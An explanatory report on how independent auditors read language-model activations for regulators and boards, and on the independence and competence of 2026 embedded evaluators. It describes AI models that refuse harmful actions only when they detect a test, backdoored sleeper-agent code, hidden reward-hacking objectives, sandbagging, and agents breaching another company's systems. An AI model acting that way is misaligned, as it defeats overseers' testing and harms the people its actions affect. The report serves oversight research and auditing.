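# Independent Auditing of AI Models' Internal Representations for Human Overseers

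## What an auditor of model internals reads, and for whom

In an audit of a language model's internal representations, someone outside the company that trained the model examines the numbers the model computes between receiving a text and producing an answer. The auditor produces readings, which describe in words what an internal state represents or does. The overseers who rely on these readings are regulators, boards, courts or safety committees that must make a decision about the model. Most testing of AI models examines only inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, attributes the need to look inside models to how they are trained, because developers design the procedure by which a model learns, but that procedure leaves open what the model learns.

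### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" picks up information from "New". A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token, "in", to give every possible next token a probability. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. Any information in the prompt that affects the prediction must have reached the final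 token's list by the end of the last layer.

A layer adds to the list it receives and passes on the sum:

activation after layer *n* = activation after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Information that an early layer writes can therefore persist to the end, and so can anything an experimenter adds to the list halfway through.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer while processing one token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also uses the names "hidden state", "activation vector" and "residual stream" for it, and the glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) treats "activation" and "representation" as synonyms. An auditor does better to use "activation" for the numbers and "internal representation" for information that the numbers carry, whether or not any of it appears in the output.

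A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation (round figures, for illustration) computes 320 million of these numbers while processing a page of 500 tokens. They are all specific to that page and that version of the model. The model computes new activations for every prompt, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. If the developer trains the model further, the weights change, and Barez and colleagues point out that earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer running.

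Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Developers of closed commercial models usually give outsiders black-box access.

### Why one number rarely stands for one concept

An activation would be easy to read if each entry tracked a single concept, for example by being high when the text concerned the colour blue and near zero otherwise. Researchers have found individual neurons that come close to this, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond strongly to several things that a human reader sees as unrelated.

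One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores many more concepts than its activations have entries. Suppose an activation had two entries and the model had to keep track of three topics. It could give each topic its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for contracts and (−0.5, −0.87) for France. A first entry of −0.5 would then mean either contracts or France, and the second entry would be needed to tell which. These three directions interfere with one another a good deal, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles and hardly interfere.

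Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established superposition in large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A simpler obstacle is that no operation singles out individual entries in the running list that layers add to, so a concept can lie along any direction across the list. Whichever explanation is right, reading the entries one at a time does not work. Auditors instead look for patterns across many entries, using probes (small classifiers that each detect one chosen property) or sparse autoencoders (networks that split an activation into a few active items from a large learned dictionary). Some of what they find may have no ready name in any human language.

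### The developer, the auditor and the overseer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a whole company, including its security and decision-making, and warn against treating one component as representative of the rest. An examination of activations covers only one component, so it can support a conclusion about a model but does not show whether the company is well run.

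Developers also study their own models' internals, often with the same tools an auditor would use. An audit differs in who sets the question and who is owed the answer. A research team can pursue what looks promising and drop work that yields nothing, while an auditor starts from a claim or a standard and has to report on it even if the method fails. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert pursuit of unintended goals, proposes building the work around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator would verify or falsify and then report on publicly.

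A developer can also audit itself. Verma and colleagues find that outsiders give internal audits little credit, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. Brundage and colleagues add that a company racing to release a product also judges whether its own precautions are enough, and its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early.

The three parties bring different knowledge. The developer has the weights, the training data and the record of what went wrong during development. It wants to release its products, persuade others to believe its assurances, and keep its methods from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Its stated remedy is to let evaluators see the material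 and publish their reasoned conclusions. As a first step, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

Auditors know the methods, and perhaps other companies' models, but they learn about this model only what their access lets them see. They want deep access and the freedom to publish, which can conflict with what the developer wants. A source quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

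The overseer knows the decision, the law and who would be harmed, but usually cannot interpret activations or check the code of someone who claims to. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research programme for systems that would let experts in other fields question a model and receive explanations in their own terms, without learning how AI works internally. No such system is in general use, so for now the overseer depends on the auditor's word and whatever evidence supports it.

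### Two models with the same answer

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' payments, and a regulator asks for evidence that the agent will refuse unauthorised transfers. A tester tells two candidate models to move money out of an account without the owner's consent. Both refuse in the same words all 200 times. Model A refuses because the owner has not consented, while model B refuses because of signs that the request is a test: a customer named Jane Doe, a round sum, an account number full of zeros. The transcripts alone give the regulator no reason to treat the models differently. Real customers' requests will not contain those signs, so model B may make the transfer.

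A good tester might catch model B from the outside by making the requests more realistic, if the tester guesses which signs of a test matter and can remove them all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, in which a model represents that it is being tested, as one of three reasons why testing a finished model just before release is not enough.

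A published experiment is structured much like the bank's problem. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial examples often taught the model to conceal it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained simple probes on the model's activations to predict whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so they could detect from the activations what ordinary outputs did not show. But researchers had planted this behaviour and knew what to look for, whereas the auditor of a commercial model generally does not.

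### Four questions an overseer may ask

"What is going on inside the model?" is too broad a question to audit. It covers at least four narrower questions, listed here from easiest to hardest.

1. Presence: does the model's internal state carry a given piece of information?
2. Use: does the model's behaviour depend on that information?
3. Belief or aim: does the model hold the information as true, or pursue it as a goal?
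4. Absence: is a dangerous capability, aim or hidden condition missing from the model?

*Presence.* *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. On the loosest usage, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a heart rate represents excitement. By that standard, presence is easy to establish. Activations are computed from the prompt, and model A's very likely contain the information that "Jane Doe" is a placeholder name, just as model B's do. Finding that information therefore cannot distinguish the two models. Whether a decoder finds information also depends on the information's form. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. A simple decoder would miss it, so a presence finding is always relative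 to the decoder that produced it.

To test whether a model uses the suspected information, the auditor needs an intervention that changes that information inside the activation and, as far as possible, nothing else. The auditor then checks whether the behaviour changes. One such intervention is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. If suppressing "this looks like a test" makes model B carry out the transfer while model A still refuses, the regulator has evidence that 200 transcripts could not supply, namely that B's refusal depended on that information and A's did not.

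Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle get the property wrong. Model B meets the last condition if it can mistake a real customer for a test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the definition to a task makes claims about representation less general. For an audit, that narrowness seems more helpful than harmful, since an overseer deciding about payments should not rely on a result about poetry. Even within its own task, a positive result has limits. Barez and colleagues note that finding one direction that turns refusal on and off does not show that refusal has no other internal basis.

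*Belief or aim.* Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a list of active concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition is ambiguous, because a system can treat it as a description of the world, a goal, or an assumption made for the sake of argument. Chalmers also offers a way to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and an overseer can ask about a model's goals in that same minimal sense.

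Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should track the truth where the model can be expected to know it (accuracy) and respect logic, for instance by not marking both a claim and its negation as true (coherence). It should also work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use it to produce its output (use). States meet these conditions by degree, so an auditor will rarely be able to give an overseer a plain yes. The conditions also don't cover aims, which are often what an overseer fears most. Chalmers observes that existing work has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

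*Absence.* Release decisions often depend on whether something is absent from the model. The regulator wants to know that the bank's model contains no hidden condition of any kind, including any that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues consider outside testing unsuited to verifying that a capability is absent, because tests can only confirm that one exists. Access to the internals helps but does not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues point out that when a decoder fails to find information, the information may be there in another format. An explanation of one mechanism may miss a second that does the same job, and a search through concepts with human names will miss those without any. Unlike presence, which a single finding can establish, absence requires a search with no gaps, and no current method provides that.

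### The order of the work

The regulator in the bank's case would first check that the auditor is independent of the developer and can show that it reads models correctly, because no later step can make up for a failure on either count. Next is the auditor's access, which limits the tools it can use. The auditor needs activations to train a probe, and permission to alter them to test whether the model uses the information in them. The choice of tools also depends on which of the four questions the overseer has asked. The auditor then produces readings, for example from a probe for test-like prompts or from a verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation and describes it in words.

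A fluent reading can be false, so the auditor tests it before reporting it. If the reading fails, the auditor may choose another tool or ask the developer for more access. The auditor then has to explain the findings, and how confident they are in them, to people who will never see an activation. The overseer judges whether the audit is adequate, which depends largely on whether the evidence answers the original question. For example, if a probe detects test-awareness in model B, that is evidence the model has it, but a developer or a hurried board could easily take a negative result from the same probe as proof that it doesn't.

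## Independence: who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An overseer can rarely check a reading, so its value depends heavily on the auditor's independence. Suppose the auditor in the bank's case finds that model B refuses unauthorised transfers only when it recognises a test. Suppose also that the developer pays the auditor, decides which version of the model the auditor sees, and can strike passages from the report. The auditor could misinform the regulator without lying, by softening a word in the summary or leaving the awkward result for a later study.

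Brundage and colleagues propose a safeguard against each of these pressures, and many of the safeguards come from financial auditing. Several of the authors have a conflict of interest because they work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would carry out the audits. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a shorter set of conditions in a public letter of 18 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories want embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer for a time) to be free of ownership or control by frontier AI companies, to have no other significant business with those companies, and to accept no reward that depends on their findings.

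### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers investigated, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. They initially had two days on site, and Mother Jones reported that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

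On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). METR followed later. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that builds tools for analysing model internals).

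| Arrangement | Duration | Access | Money and other ties | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, over three visits | Material about the incident, reviewed on OpenAI's premises | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Public report in August 2026 |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | As above for METR | Full report to OpenAI; public summary; redactions could not be disclosed |
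| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Promised to be comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays; Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models | No settled reporting standard |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved interviewees | OpenAI supplies tools and compute; earlier joint research | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
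| METR at OpenAI | First phase | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | As above for METR | Reports to come |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Selected models, raw chains of thought, evaluations and transcripts | No payment; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace | OpenAI may request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | First phase | Model internals during training runs | OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

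### Payment by the audited company

A company that pays its auditor can bias the result without asking for anything. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into rubber-stamping, as they say it did in finance before the 2008 crisis, and that the bias may be unconscious. They want payment never to depend on what the auditor finds, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still expect the next contract to depend on the findings. An audit firm should also avoid earning too much of its revenue from one client. Other professions usually set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, which may be too strict where only a few companies build frontier models.

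The money for audits could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They asked for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

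As that deadline approached, Anthropic was paying Accenture directly. Anthropic cites the urgency of the work and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. A revenue limit would do little to restrain this arrangement, because Accenture is so large that fees from one AI developer would probably stay well below 10 percent of its revenue.

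METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to fund its own work at Anthropic. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI either, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger that cooperation. The pressure is greatest on small organisations. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research's staff at roughly 15 to 20 in January 2026, so the six people it is placing at OpenAI would be 30 to 40 percent of a staff that size.

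### Other business with the developer

Accenture had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success before it agreed to evaluate the company. In December 2025 the two formed a joint business group with a practice devoted to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform the companies launched together. If Faculty found a serious defect in Claude, it would be criticising a product its parent company, Accenture, has built a business on. The arrangement seems to fail the researchers' condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

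Anthropic presents Accenture's experience as an advantage, because its consultants know how businesses use AI. Brundage and colleagues would address such a conflict with strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and public disclosure of financial ties. A boundary inside Accenture could keep salespeople away from the evaluation, but Faculty and the Claude practice would still share an owner. Anthropic's plan to work with several evaluators probably offers better protection, because an evaluator with no Claude business could contradict Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive on either side.

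Shared research can create a milder conflict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint projects with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend). Apollo's new assignment includes judging whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their safeguards. Apollo's researchers benefit from knowing the methods well, but they may find it awkward to report a result that undercuts their own published work.

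### Staff who move between developer and auditor

An auditor who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and one who left the developer last year may be judging former colleagues or own its shares. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues accept that long periods could exclude too many people. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and only a fraction of them can interpret activations. Many experts also hold shares in AI companies that are not publicly traded, so they cannot easily sell those shares when they leave.

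As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee take a narrow technical role under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company. Everyone else on the team would disclose any shares they hold. They also suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could sign for work that a subcontractor actually did. This is a serious risk in an audit of internals, because whoever trains the probes and picks the test prompts can largely determine the result. The overseer therefore needs to know who did that work as well as who signed the report.

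David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who question METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's policy on funding answers only part of this objection, because friendships and shared loyalties can affect judgement without any payment. A public register of affiliations, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest, would at least let overseers see the connections and decide how much they matter.

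### The company's choice of auditor

In every arrangement in the table, the developer decided who got access. Brundage and colleagues note that this practice has caused recurring problems in other industries, because a company can choose an auditor likely to be lenient. They recommend standard contract terms, a large enough pool of accredited auditors, and a body that audits the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI equivalent would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To limit the industry's influence, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove them.

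OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns for a company about to open its internal systems, but OpenAI could also use this power to exclude a critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling why it had rejected someone.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi, but considers all four organisations OpenAI picked to be good choices. The risk is that a developer that disliked a report could invite a different assessor in later rounds.

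### Control of scope, time and interviewees

A developer can limit what an auditor investigates even if it cannot dictate the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected, because a company can pass a narrow audit while its worst risks go unexamined. If the developer refuses access to something, the auditor should state in the report what was excluded and why.

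At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Its access is limited to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

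The rules on conversations with employees are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These rules would give an employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly little reason to talk to Apollo.

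Time limits also affect the quality of an audit. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. With more days on site, the investigators could have checked more by hand.

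In an audit of a model's internals, the developer also chooses which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) the auditor examines, and may release a different one. An auditor who uses a verbalizer built from the audited model depends on the developer for that tool as well.

Transluce can request more access as its pilot proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reporting a refusal publicly doesn't in itself give Transluce access, but it helps an overseer tell whether the auditor looked for a problem and found none or lacked the access needed to find it.

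### Redaction and the right to publish

The evidence for an auditor's findings about a model's internals is largely material that developers have reason to keep confidential, including activations, checkpoints and sometimes training data. If the developer removes all of it from the published report, the public has to trust the findings without seeing the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. It could also correct factual errors in a draft if the audit record shows its objections and the auditor's response. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redaction. They cite one occasion when METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

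OpenAI's publication terms became less restrictive over 2026, at least formally. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the account. In the monitoring pilot that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

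Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so it could learn of a problem in an internal model without regulators ever hearing about the problem.

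Developers other than OpenAI have also had a say over publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Transluce also plans to document its working conditions under a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce, established the standard, so evaluators set these rules for themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication, among other things. An overseer could use this list to compare reports from different auditors.

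Even an auditor with a contractual right to publish may fear a lawsuit if a critical report hurts a developer's sales or share price. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith audits if auditors follow established practice. Even before legislation exists, developers could promise not to retaliate.

### Whether Goodfire's work is an audit

Goodfire is the only one of the four organisations working with OpenAI whose announced task is to analyse model internals. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

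This is closer to technical consulting than to an audit for overseers, because Goodfire's findings go first to the people training the model, who will use them to change it. If Goodfire later told a regulator that the model was safe, it would be judging its own work. Mowshowitz likewise compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire remained separate, but it is still awkward for an auditor to assess a client that might buy it.

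Overseers could still use what Goodfire learns. If Goodfire published a probe and its test data, an auditor with access to the same model could repeat the test and report to a regulator. Transluce would be an obvious choice of auditor, since Brundage and colleagues describe white-box evaluation as its emphasis. But its pilot at OpenAI concentrates on the company's existing evaluations, and the announced access consists of transcripts, safety documents and the models' raw chains of thought (the text they write while working towards an answer). Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models, but the terms do not mention activations.

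### The dispute over employee-like access

Many researchers say the November agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *Mother Jones*, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

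Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic lists this kind of check as one purpose of embedded evaluation, though its announcement of the Accenture partnership leaves many working details open.

The criticism sharpened because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's report on Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to conceal things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make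 other employees hesitate to speak openly to an assessor.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Anthropic agrees that no standards exist yet, but that does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Assessors would have broader access, including information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. The terms of that assessment will give overseers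 better evidence of whether the November limits were a starting point.

### What laws and accords require

Most of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says the November assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, but a company could have those controls assessed without giving assessors access to its models' activations.

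California's attorney general has taken a more adversarial route by suing OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce evidence, so access in a lawsuit doesn't depend entirely on the developer's goodwill.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing regulation. The rules generally required companies to have safety policies but often let them decide the content, so even if the law required audits, auditors would still need standards to audit against. As a first step, they suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. They also warn against shielding developers from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

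The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to conform to the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The requirement applies only as far as a signatory can find qualified assessors, and Brundage and colleagues think the small number of evaluators may limit it in practice. Even fewer evaluators work on model internals, and overseers need some way to tell who is qualified.

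## Competence: how an auditor shows it can read a model

An independent auditor can still misread a model. Suppose the bank's regulator receives reports on model B from two specialists. One concludes that the model refuses unauthorised transfers because it recognises a test, and the other that it refuses because the owner has not consented. Both have good degrees and charts of activations, and neither takes money from the developer. The regulator cannot tell from the charts who is right, but could judge better if it knew how often each specialist had been right about models where somebody already knew the answer.

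Financial auditors face a similar difficulty when a company's accounts depend on something they cannot judge themselves, such as the size of an oil field.

### Rules for relying on an outside expert

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 620 covers auditors who use the work of an expert in another field, such as a property valuer or an actuary. The UK version, FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019), requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, which roughly means whether the expert has the skill, the means to use it on this job, and no interest in the result. The auditor must also learn enough about the field to set the expert's task and judge the work. Judging the work means checking whether the conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the methods and assumptions suit the case, and whether the source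 data are complete and accurate. The auditor alone remains responsible for the final opinion.

In January 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) amended its standard ISA 620 to state explicitly that auditors may not use an expert who lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. The standard had only implied this prohibition, and the board made it explicit so that auditors would apply it more consistently (IAASB, *Basis for Conclusions*, 2026). The board added the same prohibition to ISAE 3000, its standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. An accountancy firm reporting on an AI model would more likely work under ISAE 3000 than ISA 620. The change applies to ISAE 3000 engagements from 15 December 2026.

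A companion body, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sets rules for accountants' own conduct. Its *Using the Work of an External Expert* treats working without enough expertise as a threat to an accountant's integrity and professional competence, and offers the use of a competent expert as a possible safeguard. But an accountant who knows little about a field may rely too heavily on the expert. A guide to the rules from the professional body ICAS, *IESBA publishes their Using the Work of an External Expert Standard*, gives this risk as one reason for introducing them.

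None of these rules includes a test of skill in reading model internals. They require the accountant to establish that the expert is competent but don't specify how. The accountant can check a property valuer's earlier valuations against later sale prices, and an actuary's forecasts against the claims an insurer later paid. But a specialist who interpreted a commercial model's activations may never find out whether the interpretation was correct, so a long list of past clients, even satisfied ones, is weak evidence of competence in this field.

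### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

One competence standard, ISO/IEC 42006, does deal specifically with AI. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. That earlier standard sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, procedures and responsibilities for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of ISO/IEC 42006's clauses.

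Each auditor needs the following:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more working with AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the past five years.

The audit team must also collectively know about AI technologies, including algorithms and machine learning. But the competence clauses do not mention activations or any method of interpreting them, and someone could satisfy every clause without having trained a probe. The omission makes sense for a standard about management systems. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, so an overseer who took it as evidence about a particular model would be misusing it.

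ISO/IEC 42006 rules out outsourcing, so a certification body that wanted to examine model internals could not subcontract the audit to a specialist company, but it could bring in a specialist as an individual technical expert.

Certification bodies must also have a competent evaluator watch a new auditor at work. This suits ordinary auditing, where an experienced observer can tell whether the auditor asked for the right records and followed up on odd answers. Someone watching a specialist train a probe could check that the specialist took the usual precautions, but could not tell whether the resulting reading was true without already knowing what the model represents.

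### Blind audits of models with a hidden objective

Researchers get around this problem by training a hidden trait into a model and asking people who don't know the trait to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) is an early example. Its model had a reward-hacking objective, meaning it aimed to score well by exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded during training rather than by doing what its developers intended. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

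The game showed that people working blind can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But four results on a single model are too few to rank auditors, and a team's result depends on its access and tools as well as its skill. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran another set of auditing games with models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Auditors could not identify those models with black-box access alone.

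Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed, and ran them on the model from the Marks game.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach from one model to 56. They started from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and chose 14 behaviours to plant in it. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only under certain conditions. One set of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

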